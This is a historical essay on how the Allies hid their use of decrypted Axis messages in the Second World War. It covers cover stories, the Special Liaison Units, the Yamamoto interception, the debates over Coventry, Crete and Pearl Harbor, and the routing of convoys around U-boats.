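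The Ninth Air Force supported the American armies in France and Germany. Its intelligence staff received a steady flow of material from "Y", the service that listened to German radio traffic, studied its patterns and took bearings on transmitters. The Germans knew that the Allies were listening, so a report that appeared to come from Y would not have surprised them. Y material was often fragmentary and supported more than one conclusion, so officers who could see Ultra used it to pick the right one.

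Soon after German jets appeared on the western front, Y showed that ordinary fighters took off whenever the jets did but stayed in the rear. Ultra revealed that these fighters were protecting the jets' airfields during take-off and landing, and the Y staff could then offer this explanation as a guess. Similarly, direction finding could trace a German unit to a small area, but seldom to a particular airfield if the area had several. Ultra supplied the exact airfield, which the staff presented as "another accurate guess".

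In January 1945 the Germans moved many of their fighter units east to meet a Soviet offensive. From Y alone, the staff could tell that the force in the west had shrunk and which bases had gone silent, and could work out fairly well which units had left. With Ultra to check their reasoning, they could name the units with much more confidence and precision. When Ultra showed that a unit had moved, they also searched the Y material for signs of the move so that they could report it from Y alone.

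This was better cover than Boniface because most of it was true. A German who captured one of these reports would have found real evidence and reasoning that led to the stated conclusion. Only the staff's confidence came from Ultra. Their colleagues also had more reason to believe such a report than to believe an unnamed spy. The danger was that the staff might guess right too often and eventually look suspicious. The August 1945 rules also required cover for Y, which the Allies used as cover for Ultra.

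The officers who handled Ultra needed a cover for their own work. At one of the Ninth Air Force's tactical commands, the Ultra officer served as the headquarters' expert on the German air force. He received all the ordinary reports on the subject and used them to write articles for the daily intelligence summary, so his colleagues had no reason to wonder why he knew so much.

### Supply ships to North Africa

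The German and Italian forces in North Africa depended on supplies brought by sea. In June 1941 Bletchley Park broke an Italian machine cipher that carried messages about this shipping. According to Hinsley, decrypts of this cipher rose from 600 in July 1941 to 4,000 in July 1942. The British used the decrypts to sink a large share of the ships, so they needed cover to explain a long series of losses.

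In a 1993 talk at Cambridge, Hinsley described how the British provided this cover. Before they attacked a ship, one of their aircraft or submarines had to sight it and report the sighting by radio, and the Germans and Italians had to intercept the report. The crew did not know that planners had sent them where they would see the ship, so if captured, they could honestly say they had found it on patrol. The planners followed this procedure for every ship, even when they had seventeen to choose from and could attack only five at a time.

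Hinsley said that as a result the enemy credited the British with 400 submarines, when they had 25, and with a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when they had three aircraft there. A sighting explained the loss of a single ship, but not how so few aircraft could find so many ships. The cover therefore worked best on an enemy who greatly overestimated British strength, as an imaginary example shows. Suppose the British would find three convoys in ten without decrypts and all of them with decrypts. Finding five out of five is then about 400 times as likely with decrypts as without (1/0.3⁵). An enemy who had put the chance that the British were reading its cipher at one in a thousand should now put it at almost 30%. But if the enemy believes the British have enough aircraft to find nine convoys in ten without decrypts, five sightings in a row are only 1.7 times as likely with them, and its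 estimate should hardly change.

Even successful cover did not stop the enemy from responding to its losses. In his earlier lecture, Hinsley said that the sinkings led Germany to send more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean. These forces neutralised Malta, from which the British attacked the ships. For some months around the end of 1941, the British could still read the shipping cipher but could do much less with it.

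The evidence for the sighting procedure is good but incomplete. Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park and was the official historian of British wartime intelligence, and the written rules of 1944 match his account, although they date from after the campaign. His figures in the Cambridge talk are less reliable. He said the British had sunk 60% of the shipping just before the battle of Gazala in May 1942 and again just before the battle of Alamein that October. In 1992 he had said the decrypts were of little use against shipping in the months before Gazala, and had put the October loss at 45% of the cargo.

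According to an often-repeated story, the British once sank a convoy from Naples without arranging a sighting first. To explain the attack, they supposedly radioed thanks to an invented agent in the city, using a cipher they expected the Germans to read. Hinsley did not mention this at Cambridge, even when a member of the audience asked how the British had disguised Ultra. The USCIB review includes invented agents' reports among the five disguises but gives no example like this one. Unless a record of the message turns up, the story is best treated as an anecdote.

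### The interception of Admiral Yamamoto

In April 1943, the Americans intercepted a Japanese naval message that gave them a chance to kill Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Combined Fleet, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. *Operation Vengeance*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), dates the interception to 14 April, while the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2023) gives 13 April. The message was sent in the JN-25 code to air units and a garrison in the Solomon Islands. The codebreakers could read only fragments at first, according to Far Outliers' *Code-breaking Triumph in the Solomons, 1943* (2021), an extract from Liza Mundy's *Code Girls*. But these fragments suggested that Yamamoto would fly to the island of Ballale on 18 April.

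A fuller version took another 18 hours. According to the text in USNI's *The Solomons Campaign*, Yamamoto would leave at 0600 in a medium bomber escorted by six fighters, land at 0800, visit a second base by boat and fly on at 1100.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, discussed with his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, whether to attack. Layton had known Yamamoto personally. He thought no other Japanese admiral had the same stature or originality and that losing him would badly damage the Japanese navy's morale. Nimitz ordered the attack and, Layton believed, made the decision alone.

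The main objection to attacking Yamamoto was that it might show the Japanese that the Americans had read the message. The attack would have been very hard to pass off as luck. The target was 400 miles from the American base on Guadalcanal, and the fighters had to fly a 600-mile detour to avoid detection. Only the army's P-38s could reach it, and even they needed larger fuel tanks, which the Americans flew in from New Guinea. The mission's leader had a ship's compass fitted to his aircraft for the long flight and planned to intercept Yamamoto at 0934 local time.

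The pilots heard that their target was an important person and that Australian coastwatchers, who observed Japanese movements from behind the lines, had reported the flight from near Rabaul. This story was weak because the Americans had approved their plan the day before the flight, so a coastwatcher would have had to know Yamamoto's schedule in advance. Seeing his bomber take off would have given the Americans at most two hours' warning, the planned length of his flight to Ballale. The pilots soon worked out that the information came from intercepted messages.

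Sixteen P-38s flew the mission on 18 April and shot down both bombers carrying Yamamoto and his staff. The Americans recorded the action as a routine air clash, according to the South Pacific WWII Museum, and their public learned of Yamamoto's death only when Japan announced it on 21 May. Cox writes that the pilots' loose talk angered the navy so much that it reduced the mission leader's award from a Medal of Honor to a Navy Cross. Some accounts add that the Americans sent later patrols to the same area to make the interception look routine, but Cox does not mention these patrols. N.Z. Press Association's *YAMAMOTO'S END* told newspaper readers about the broken code in September 1945, days after Japan's formal surrender.

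The attack would have broken the rules that applied in Europe a year later. No reconnaissance aircraft went ahead to give the Japanese another explanation for it, and the pilots' orders depended on the exact time and place in the decrypt. But the stakes were unusually high. For example, if the attack added a one-in-five chance of losing JN-25, Yamamoto's death had to be worth more than a fifth of everything the Americans still expected to gain from reading the code. Layton argued about the value of killing Yamamoto, and Cox does not record what Layton or Nimitz thought the code was worth.

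The fact that the Americans kept reading JN-25 does not show that the risk was small, because they may have been helped by doubts the Japanese already had about their army's ciphers. The naval staff officer who sent out Yamamoto's schedule feared the enemy was reading the army's messages, so he ordered that it not go through army channels, but it went through them anyway. After Yamamoto's death, the Japanese navy could therefore blame the army's ciphers instead of its own, an explanation the Americans had done nothing to create.

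## Limiting who knew: Special Liaison Units and the rules for commanders

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it, because any of them may talk, lose a paper or be captured. The pilots who intercepted Yamamoto worked out that the Americans had read a Japanese message, and some of them talked. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving it away in a year. The chance of a leak that year is about 10% if 100 people know it and about 63% if 1,000 do. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, every extra person lowers the secret's persistence, even if nobody acts on what they know.

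But many decrypts were useful only if commanders received them within hours. The British therefore set up Special Liaison Units (SLUs), which bypassed the ordinary signals staff and delivered Ultra to a few named officers at each headquarters. The National Archives' *Special Liaison Units*, a catalogue entry for their records, calls them a "secure and speedy way" to pass messages to operational commands. Security and speed often conflicted.

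### From Bletchley Park to a general

Early one morning, an American tactical air command received an Ultra message about a large number of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. By the end of the day, its pilots claimed to have destroyed more than 400 of them. A postwar summary of American officers' reports, held in the NSA's records, describes this case and how such messages reached a headquarters.

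After codebreakers solved a message, it went to Hut 3, the section of Bletchley Park that corrected, translated and distributed decrypts from the German army and air force. Hut 3 reported facts and left estimates of German intentions to others. Its wording occasionally confused the Americans. Some readers didn't realize that when a British adviser wrote that a depot "disposed of" a certain amount of fuel, he meant that the depot had it available.

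Commanders normally received a summary or paraphrase. But in May 1941, Churchill sent General Wavell, the commander in the Middle East, the full translation of a decrypt about the exhausted German forces at Tobruk. Churchill thought the actual text more impressive, according to Gilbert's *Churchill and Intelligence* (2011).

Hut 3 also chose which headquarters would receive each message. Army groups, which commanded several armies, received more than the armies did. German estimates of Allied positions, for example, usually went only to army groups. Some American officers at the lower headquarters were satisfied with this, but others wanted more news of the wider war.

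The British then enciphered the message in one of two systems reserved for Ultra. One was the one-time pad, a set of random numbers that the sender and receiver used once and destroyed. The other was Typex, a British cipher machine. A special radio unit at the headquarters received the message, and the SLU deciphered it.

Armies had to use one-time pads instead of cipher machines. The rule dated from the North African campaign, when the Germans might have overrun an army headquarters and captured a machine. Pads were more secure, but a station with a machine could handle at least three times as many messages with the same staff, and errors caused by bad reception were harder to correct on a pad. The rule stayed in force in 1944 and 1945, when the danger had mostly passed, so the headquarters nearest the fighting had the slowest system.

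The SLU usually delivered messages four times a day, but it brought the most urgent ones, marked with four or five Zs, at once. At an American headquarters, a specially trained officer signed for each message and kept it in a private office, often a guarded tent or a trailer. Most mornings this officer briefed the general and a few senior staff for 15 to 30 minutes. The Marburg message was too urgent to hold for a briefing, so the command's chief of staff and head of intelligence saw it immediately. They sent a reconnaissance aircraft over the area, and the pilot's report of the vehicles gave them a cover story for the attack.

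After use, the officer destroyed the paper or returned it to the SLU, which logged every copy. No headquarters below an army group could keep an original message, and the headquarters closest to the enemy had the fewest hours to use one. Recipients could not carry messages with them or send them out of the headquarters. Churchill had been giving similar orders since at least November 1941, when he told General Auchinleck, Wavell's successor, to burn "all special stuff" while at the front.

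### Why the units answered to London

Winterbotham, who later wrote *The Ultra Secret*, formed the SLUs and supervised the distribution of Ultra. He headed the air department of MI6, the British secret intelligence service. According to the Crypto Museum, he reported directly to the head of MI6. Oz at War's *Special Liaison Unit 9 RAF (SLU 9)* traces the units to an Anglo-American agreement of May 1943, but this is probably too late, because the National Archives' *The history of the Special Liaison Units* catalogues an official history that covers 1940 to 1945.

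The commander of an SLU had direct access to the commander-in-chief and advised on the safe use of Ultra, according to 1943 terms in a document released by the US Department of Defense. But the commander-in-chief did not control the unit. In the later campaign in western Europe, the SLUs with American forces took their orders from another SLU at the headquarters of General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander.

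The reason given for central control in the March 1944 rules was that a leak at one point could "dry up the source all over the world". A commander who used Ultra carelessly would get all the benefit of a local success, but commanders on every front would share the loss if the Germans changed their ciphers. In the dice example without cover, the owner did best to wait for a 4. A commander who counted only his own tenth of the expected loss, with nine others bearing the rest, would act even when the stakes were 1.

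Central control also let London move staff and equipment to wherever traffic was heaviest. But the SLU officers had little instruction about their place in the chain of command, and their relations with the headquarters they served were sometimes poor. Several American Ultra officers suggested commanding the SLUs themselves, which would make it easier to get supplies and transport for both groups. The official history of the units raised "grave objections", arguing that the Americans knew too little about ciphers to check the units' work and that the units had to be free to move. The American summary disputed both arguments, since the senior SLU officer could still supervise the deciphering and few headquarters could have spared their unit anyway.

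### Who could see Ultra

An Anglo-American agreement of June 1943, released by the Department of Defense (1943), restricted this intelligence to people who needed it for their duties and bound both countries' officers to the same regulations. The War Department's rules of March 1944 listed the posts at each level of command whose holders could receive it. The department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), issued in July, set similar rules for the Pacific and Asia. Air force headquarters had equivalent lists.

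| Headquarters | Europe, North Africa and the Middle East | Pacific and Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Army group or higher | Commander, chief of staff, heads of intelligence, operations and plans, and signal intelligence officer | The same posts, some deputies and the senior signal officer |
| Army | Commander, chief of staff, and heads of intelligence and operations | The same posts and some deputies |
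| Corps | Only if operating independently, with special authority from the army group | Only if operating independently, with the theatre commander's permission |
| Division | None | Only if operating independently, with the theatre commander's permission |

Ultra normally stopped at army headquarters. Sending it lower would have taken the papers closer to the enemy and added many recipients, because an army usually had several corps and each corps had several divisions. The USCIB review found no record of Ultra going to a division, even in the Pacific.

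An army could still pass the substance of a message down as a disguised order. One American officer, whose army served for a time under British command, instead presented it as reasoning or speculation in notes on the ordinary intelligence reports.

Before seeing any Ultra, a new recipient had a briefing on the source, read the rules and signed a form acknowledging the penalties for breaking the secrecy laws during or after the war. The SLU kept the list of recipients for its headquarters and sent every change to London or Washington. A recipient who moved to another post lost access and signed a second undertaking.

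Under the rules, it was "highly undesirable" to transfer anyone with an intimate knowledge of Ultra to a post where the enemy might capture them. Commanders also had to keep SLU staff away from places where capture was likely. In practice, knowing about Ultra could rule an officer out for a later job at the front, which limited how a headquarters could use its best-informed people.

The European rules allowed a commander to authorise staff beyond those on the lists. Another paragraph required commanders to apply through the SLU to London or Washington and give reasons, but it did not limit the number of additions. According to the USCIB review, an American army, apparently the Third, added two intelligence officers, and the Ninth Air Force added four officers. An American visitor counted about 16 recipients at the headquarters of General Alexander's Fifteenth Army Group in Italy.

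Even there, few recipients outside the intelligence staff ever saw an original message. Being on the list mainly let them stay in Alexander's nine o'clock meeting after everyone else had left and hear the intelligence staff's assessment. At the US Fifth Army, which belonged to the same army group, even the head of operations was not a recipient.

The Pacific rules were stricter about extra recipients. Each had to be an intelligence or operations officer who was "absolutely necessary", and London or Washington had to approve each one. A corps or division could have no extra recipients. Under the rules, holding a listed post did not by itself entitle an officer to see Ultra.

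The loophole served a good purpose, however, because an official list could not show who did the work at a particular headquarters. American Ultra officers often arrived to find that some people on the list had little use for Ultra, while others who needed it had been left off. They most often wanted to add the officer who chose bombing targets, the head of the section that tracked enemy units and the chief of signal intelligence. Some recommended starting with only the general and the head of intelligence, then adding others after watching how the staff worked. That would have given Ultra to people who could make better use of it, without necessarily increasing the number of recipients.

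### Marshall's letter and the American officers

*Letter from G.C. Marshall to General Eisenhower* (Marshall, 1944) set out how American field commands in Europe would receive Ultra. George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, sent it on 15 March, the same day as the War Department's rules. It confirmed that British-controlled SLUs would deliver the messages and placed at least one American specialist at each field command that received them.

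These specialists, known as representatives, evaluated Ultra, combined it with other intelligence and explained it to the general and senior staff. They also advised on how to use it without endangering the source. They belonged to the War Department's intelligence office in London, but worked under the field command's head of intelligence and were subject to that command's discipline.

About 28 officers served as representatives in Europe, and only two were regular soldiers. Most were lawyers, and the rest included teachers, reporters and an engineer. They trained in Hut 3, and a few also visited commands in the Mediterranean. Several later said they had needed to know more about tactics or the organisation of the German forces. British commands had no such specialists and left Ultra to their regular intelligence staff. The American summary contains no judgment on which system was better,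 though one representative thought the work should eventually become part of the ordinary intelligence section.

Their semi-independence helped the representatives correct officers who outranked them. Their hardest task was stopping recipients from acting on Ultra without cover. A commander responsible for winning a battle could find the temptation "well-nigh irresistible". Daily reminders did not fully solve the problem, and one representative put up a poster that reduced the rules to five points. Representatives could check written summaries before they went out, but they could not listen to every discussion or read every tactical order.

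In the Pacific, SLUs served British headquarters and answered to London, while special security officers served American headquarters and answered to the War Department's head of intelligence in Washington. The American officers and their staff deciphered and delivered the messages, kept the lists and advised on security, which in Europe was largely the work of the SLUs. In both systems, the local commander controlled the officer who guarded Ultra only in matters of administration and discipline. The US Navy used its own specially trained officers.

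### Ultra as a guide to other intelligence

The representatives agreed in their reports that Ultra was usually more valuable as a guide to other intelligence than as a separate source of targets. It helped the staff choose between conflicting prisoner statements, agents' reports, photographs and Y intercepts.

During the Normandy campaign, a captured German pilot said his unit was based near a town called Essay. An intelligence officer at an American air wing, who did not have access to Ultra, knew of an airfield at Lessay but none at Essay, and recommended bombing Lessay. The Ultra representative at the wing's higher command remembered a message that placed German fighters at Essay and nearby Lonrai. Another Ultra message had shown that the Germans had ploughed the Lessay field and dug trenches across it. The command called off the raid and sent a reconnaissance aircraft, which photographed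 airstrips at Essay, Lonrai and a third place that Ultra had not mentioned. The command's aircraft attacked all three the next day.

When a representative joined the US Ninth Army near Rennes, he learned from Ultra that the army's estimate of the German garrison at Brest was 50% too low. A count of prisoners confirmed this within a week, and the army's senior officers listened to him from then on. The representatives had reason to stress the value of their work, but the prisoner count and the airfield photographs were independent evidence that Ultra was right.

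The representatives also warned against relying on Ultra alone. They could easily lose touch with the rest of the intelligence section and treat Ultra as a substitute for studying other evidence. An experienced officer in the Mediterranean thought it could mislead a beginner as often as it helped. Besides increasing the risk of a leak, distributing the raw messages more widely would therefore have risked misleading the recipients unless trained people went with the messages.

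Restricting Ultra caused friction within headquarters. Colleagues wondered what the representatives did behind a locked door. Some representatives used cover titles such as "Russian Liaison", but curiosity still led to jealousy and hard feelings at several commands. The summary suggested that the head of intelligence should simply have told the staff that special material was arriving and forbidden them to speculate about it. Most representatives also had no one to relieve them and worked seven days a week, and some commands gave them other duties.

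The corps staff on Okinawa who wanted the original intelligence instead of orders based on it had a strong case, because they ran the fighting ashore almost alone for the first three weeks. The special security officer with XXIV Corps recommended that any corps operating independently have Ultra and an officer to handle it. He also acknowledged that Ultra had helped air and naval commands most, and that an army in a larger campaign should have no trouble turning the important intelligence into orders for its corps.

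### The order of April 1945

On 19 April 1945, less than three weeks before Germany surrendered, Winterbotham issued a final instruction to everyone cleared for Ultra. The National Archives' *Instructions of 19 April 1945* (1945) summarises it as an order "never to reveal, mention, hint at, write or lecture about" the secret. The instruction also gave reasons for the ban, and the Admiralty applied it to its own recipients. Many of them were about to return to civilian life, where no SLU would collect their papers or watch what they said.

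## What secrecy cost: Coventry, Crete and Pearl Harbor

A government that protects a secret source can cause harm in three ways. It can let an attack it knows about go ahead because stopping it would reveal the source. It can give a commander intelligence but forbid him to act on it. Or it can withhold the intelligence from him altogether. A better cover story for the source might allow a commander to act on intelligence he has, but it wouldn't help one who never received it. Coventry, Crete and Pearl Harbor are the best-known alleged examples of these harms.

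### Coventry, 14 November 1940

German bombers attacked the industrial city of Coventry from about eight in the evening on 14 November 1940 until half past five the next morning. Gilbert (2008) counts 300 bombers and 507 civilian dead, while an official account in The London Gazette (1948) gives nearly 500 aircraft.

In *The Ultra Secret*, Winterbotham claimed that a decrypt naming Coventry arrived at three that afternoon and that he telephoned the news to Downing Street. In his telling, Churchill then chose to protect Ultra rather than evacuate the city. In *Myth*, McIver (2002) compared this account with two other books of the 1970s, one in which Churchill knew two days ahead and another in which the intelligence chief William Stephenson advised him to let the city burn. The three versions disagree about when the warning came and who delivered it.

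The British knew that a big raid was coming. By 11 November Bletchley Park had broken a message about an operation called Moonlight Sonata. The message gave no date and referred to four target areas only by number. It also contained the word *Korn*, German for grain, which turned out to mean Coventry. R. V. Jones, an Air Ministry scientist who studied the radio beams that guided German bombers, thought the word described how a radar screen looked during jamming. A captured map marked four target areas in southern England, so Air Intelligence told Churchill on 12 November to expect an attack on London, the Thames Valley or the coasts of Kent or Essex.

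Two other clues pointed to the Midlands. According to an Air Staff note in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water" October-November 1940*, a German prisoner told his room-mate that every bomber in the Luftwaffe would attack Coventry and Birmingham at the full moon. Early on 12 November, Jones received a decrypt about a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. Gilbert therefore goes a little too far in saying that the decrypts gave no clue to the destination. But the decrypt didn't connect the three cities with Moonlight Sonata, and the analysts trusted the map more than the prisoner.

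On the day of the raid, Churchill acted as though he expected the bombs to fall on London. He was on his way to the country when he read the latest intelligence in his car and told the driver to turn back. He sent the Downing Street typists home and ordered two of his private secretaries to a deep shelter, then waited on the Air Ministry roof for bombers that never came. One of the secretaries, John Colville, wrote in his diary that day that the Air Ministry was finding it difficult to determine the target, and his entry is better evidence than a book written from memory 34 years later.

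The British identified the target at about three in the afternoon, when they found that the German beams crossed over Coventry. Winterbotham may have remembered this report as a decrypt. Jones received the same decrypts as Winterbotham and said no such message existed. Winterbotham made other large mistakes. Tordella pointed out in *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham* that Winterbotham credited the Japanese navy with Enigma machines it never used. McIver lists Hinsley among the historians who rejected the Coventry story. In his 1992 lecture, Hinsley went further and said there was no substance to claims that Ultra had been of any value in the Blitz.

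Churchill did not face the choice Winterbotham described. The British could find the beams with radio receivers, without reading Enigma, so they could defend Coventry openly. At three that morning the Air Staff had issued orders for a counter-plan, Cold Water, to jam the beams, bomb the transmitters and the German airfields, and concentrate night fighters and anti-aircraft guns against the raiders. Gilbert adds that fire engines and civil defence workers came from the surrounding towns and that 100 British fighters were in the air. A week earlier Churchill had ordered more guns for Coventry, and by then the city had five times as many per head as London. Nobody evacuated the city's 238,000 people, but there were only about five hours to do it. The defences failed mainly because fighters and guns in 1940 could seldom hit bombers in the dark.

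The documents show that nobody sacrificed Coventry to protect Ultra, but whether the analysts should have put the clues together is still debatable. Jones later wrote that he had not seen the report on the prisoner, and two days after the raid an officer at Bletchley Park complained that the air force was not sharing its data on the beams. If secrecy harmed Coventry, it probably did so through these barriers between departments. The story that Coventry was sacrificed survives even among professionals, and The Week's *History detective* describes hearing it from people at the top of the intelligence world.

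### Crete, May 1941

German parachute and glider troops landed on Crete on 20 May 1941, and by 1 June they had driven out an Allied force almost twice the size of their own. The outcome depended on the airfield at Maleme, in the west. On the first night, the New Zealand battalion on the hill above it withdrew because its commander wrongly thought the Germans had overrun two of his companies. The Germans took the hill unopposed and began flying in reinforcements.

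General Bernard Freyberg, the Allied commander, had known a great deal about the plan. *The Battle of Crete 1941*, a study of the Ultra signals, reproduces the main ones. According to a signal of 6 May, parachutists would first seize the airfields at Maleme, Heraklion and Retimo, aircraft would then bring more troops, and ships would follow with anti-aircraft guns and supplies. On 12 May, Freyberg's headquarters circulated a paper stating that the whole German plan depended on the airfields and that landings from the sea would be "of secondary importance". A signal of 19 May forecast the attack for the next day.

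In *The truth about Crete*, a letter published in The Spectator in 1991, Freyberg's son Paul argued that his father was not allowed to use this knowledge. By Paul's account, General Wavell told Freyberg about Ultra in a villa garden on 30 April and forbade him to act on it without another source. Most of the troops were along the beaches instead of near the airfields. On 12 May Freyberg sent word that he could not hold Crete unless the rule changed. Wavell replied the next day that the authorities in England would rather lose Crete than risk Ultra.

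If Wavell wrote that, the government knowingly risked the battle for Crete to protect a source. The evidence is thin, however. Paul Freyberg had a letter from Wavell dated 8 May, but by his description it showed only that Wavell had briefed his father and forbidden him to mention the source to anyone else on Crete. His evidence for the ban on moving troops was what his father had told him shortly before dying in 1963, and the reply of 13 May, which he did not say he had. Hinsley gave him some support, writing that the rules were if anything stricter in early 1941 than later, when the British had more air reconnaissance and prisoners to provide cover.

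There are three reasons to doubt that the rule kept the troops on the beaches. Ralph Bennett, who wrote some of the signals to Freyberg at Bletchley Park, found no evidence that General Wilson, the commander in Greece that April, was forbidden to use Ultra without cover, and Wilson did use it. Churchill went to great trouble to get the German plan to Freyberg, which would have been odd if London did not want him to act on it. The rule also barred only actions based on Ultra alone, and Freyberg could have given other reasons for sending more men to Maleme. British commanders on Crete had expected an airborne attack on the same airfields since November 1940, and orders issued before he arrived had called Maleme essential to the defence.

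The historians Antony Beevor and Callum MacDonald argue that on 21 May Freyberg misread an Ultra signal as a warning of an imminent landing from the sea, and fatally delayed the counter-attack on Maleme to prepare for it. Ian McGibbon, writing in NZHistory's *The Controversies*, counters that an earlier start might have failed too, because only two battalions were to attack and the Germans at the airfield had already received fresh troops. He does fault Freyberg for leaving the ground west of the nearby Tavronitis River unguarded.

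Freyberg had some reason to worry about the sea. According to a summary that Bletchley Park prepared for him on 13 May, 10,000 of the invaders would come by ship. The summary mixed decrypts with guesswork, and nobody told Freyberg which was which. In the end, two flotillas set out with about a battalion each, and the Royal Navy destroyed one and scattered the other. The navy had also taken the threat seriously. *The Battle of Crete* (Cunningham, 1948) gives the purpose of its operations as preventing landings from the sea, although the navy knew that an airborne invasion was coming.

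The two explanations concern different decisions, so both could be true. A rule about Ultra might explain where the troops stood on 20 May, and a misread signal might explain the delay a day later. The surviving signals show most of what Bletchley Park sent, but not everything that reached Freyberg or what Wavell told him to do with it. The schools website Teaching History with 100 Objects nevertheless presents the order not to move troops as fact.

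Some of the signals never went to Freyberg. On 21 May, Bletchley Park told Cairo that the Germans believed they could use Maleme airfield, but the message was marked "General Freyberg not informed". If he had received it, it might have been his first news of what had happened there overnight.

Historians also disagree about how much the intelligence mattered. Hinsley thought it had made the German victory Pyrrhic. *The Battle of Crete 1941* concludes that the battle would have gone the same way without Ultra, since the decrypts mostly confirmed what the defenders already expected and arrived too late to help once the fighting began. If that is right, a ban on using the decrypts would have done less harm than Paul Freyberg believed.

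### Pearl Harbor, December 1941

Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 and killed about 2,400 Americans. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the army forces assigned to protect it. Neither man was on the distribution list for Magic. The navy had sent Kimmel the substance of several Japanese diplomatic messages in July, but then stopped doing so.

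| Magic message | Contents | What reached Hawaii before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September, translated 9 October | Tokyo asks its Honolulu consulate to report the warships in Pearl Harbor by area, dividing the harbour into five | Nothing |
| 22 November | Tokyo extends its deadline for a diplomatic settlement to 29 November, after which things will happen "automatically" | General warnings of war, without the deadline |
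| 1 and 2 December | Tokyo orders diplomatic posts to destroy codes and cipher machines | The navy tells Kimmel, who does not tell Short |
| 6 and 7 December | Tokyo ends the negotiations and tells its ambassador to deliver the note at 1 p.m. Washington time | Nothing |

The general warnings were strong but pointed to targets elsewhere. On 27 November the navy sent Kimmel a "war warning" that listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. The same day, the army told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment but that he should not alarm civilians. Short prepared for sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so they were easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. He reported to Washington that he had taken precautions against sabotage, and nobody there told him that this was not enough.

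On the morning of the attack, officers in Washington noticed that 1 p.m. their time was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. General Marshall wrote a further warning shortly before noon. He did not telephone it, partly because he feared the Japanese might be listening. The army's radio link to Hawaii was not working, so the warning went by commercial telegraph and reached Short hours after the attack.

Officials kept Magic in Washington because every message they re-sent gave the Japanese another chance to discover the break, and because they thought a central staff could judge the material better than commanders who saw only pieces of it. But the navy had placed a Purple machine in the Philippines, where the Japanese were far more likely to capture it. Officials who had accepted that risk cannot have thought it too dangerous to send Magic to Hawaii.

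A joint committee of Congress, set up amid a political fight over who was to blame, reported in 1946 that Washington appeared to have treated the breaking of the codes as more important than the information in the messages. It called this a "rather specious premise". The remark referred to the many officials in Washington who had been left in ignorance, though writers often apply it to Hawaii. The committee also concluded that Kimmel and Short, in Hawaii, should have received the messages about ships in the harbour, but that both men had failed to respond properly to the warnings they did have. It called these failures errors of judgment, not dereliction of duty.

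The premise had some merit, because Japan went on using the cipher. Hinsley notes that early in 1944, decrypts of Japanese reports from Berlin to Tokyo helped the Allies locate German divisions before the Normandy landings. A leak in 1941 might have deprived them of this intelligence. But Washington could have told Hawaii more and still protected the source by sending the substance of the decrypts without the text, as the navy did when it told Kimmel about the destruction of the codes.

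The records show which diplomatic messages Washington had read and when, and that most never went to Hawaii. None of the messages named Pearl Harbor as a target. Tokyo did not tell its diplomats about the plan, and the US Navy could not yet read JN-25. Japan probably never sent the coded weather broadcast announcing war that some people claim officials suppressed, and it would have added little to the orders to destroy codes. No document shows that President Roosevelt knew of the attack and let it happen.

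It is much harder to say what the missing messages would have changed. Kimmel maintained that he would have acted differently if he had seen them, but by then he knew about the attack and had a reputation to defend. The Philippines are a better test, because commanders there had access to Magic and had heard about Pearl Harbor, yet Japanese aircraft still caught much of their air force on the ground about nine hours after that attack. Sending Magic to Hawaii would have made an alert more likely but would not have guaranteed one.

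### Were lives knowingly given up for Ultra?

None of these is a well-documented case of a government that foresaw particular deaths, could have prevented them, and chose not to in order to protect Ultra. Crete comes closest, and a copy of Wavell's letter of 13 May would strengthen the case considerably. Even so, the letter would show a willingness to lose a battle, rather than a decision to allow particular deaths that had been foreseen.

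Smaller sacrifices almost certainly happened. Reconnaissance had to come before an attack, and when bad weather or lack of time ruled it out, a supply ship might reach port or a German unit might escape. The ship's cargo or the unit's guns might later kill Allied soldiers. Nobody could have known in advance which soldiers would die, and no historian can now trace their deaths to a particular decision.

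The lack of documents is weaker evidence against these small decisions than against a plan to abandon Coventry. Such a plan would have involved the Prime Minister, the Air Staff and the civil defence services, whose surviving papers from that week show them trying to defend the city. A commander who called off an attack because he had no cover story for the intelligence was not supposed to write down the reason, and he had orders to burn or return the decrypt.

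## Steering convoys away from U-boats or attacking the U-boats

When a decrypt showed where U-boats were waiting, the Admiralty could often steer a convoy around them, which is called evasive routing. The Allies could instead use the decrypt offensively, by sending ships or aircraft to sink the U-boats.

Routing convoys around U-boats gave less away than attacking them, because a captain who found no ships could explain it in many ways. In June 1941 ten U-boats were thinly spread across the likely convoy routes in heavy fog. The Admiralty knew roughly where they were from decrypts and sent the convoys from Halifax around them, according to *Battle of Atlantic, June-July Patrols in North Atlantic, 1941*, a forum extract from Clay Blair's history of the U-boat war. The captains could blame the fog, gaps in their line or a change in the convoy timetable. If aircraft surprised a captain at a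 mid-ocean meeting point far from any convoy, he had fewer explanations, one of which was that the enemy had read the order to meet there.

Evasion also achieved less than attack, because U-boats that missed one convoy could look for the next. So under Axelrod's rule, the Allies should have evaded routinely and attacked only when the gain was large.

### Evasive routing in 1941

Admiral Dönitz directed his U-boats by radio from France. After they sailed, he gave them a point to head for and then a place in a patrol line. The first captain to sight a convoy sent signals that brought in the others to form a "wolf pack". Captains also reported their positions and fuel, and asked permission to change plans or go home. The US Navy's secret history of the campaign, which Bray (1994) edited as *Ultra in the Atlantic*, calls this "operational bookkeeping by radio". Anyone who could read the messages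 had almost the same information about the U-boats as Dönitz did.

*Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) gives British, German and American views of how the Allies used decrypted German messages. Patrick Beesly had been deputy head of the Admiralty room that tracked U-boats, Kenneth Knowles had run its American counterpart, and Jürgen Rohwer was a German naval historian.

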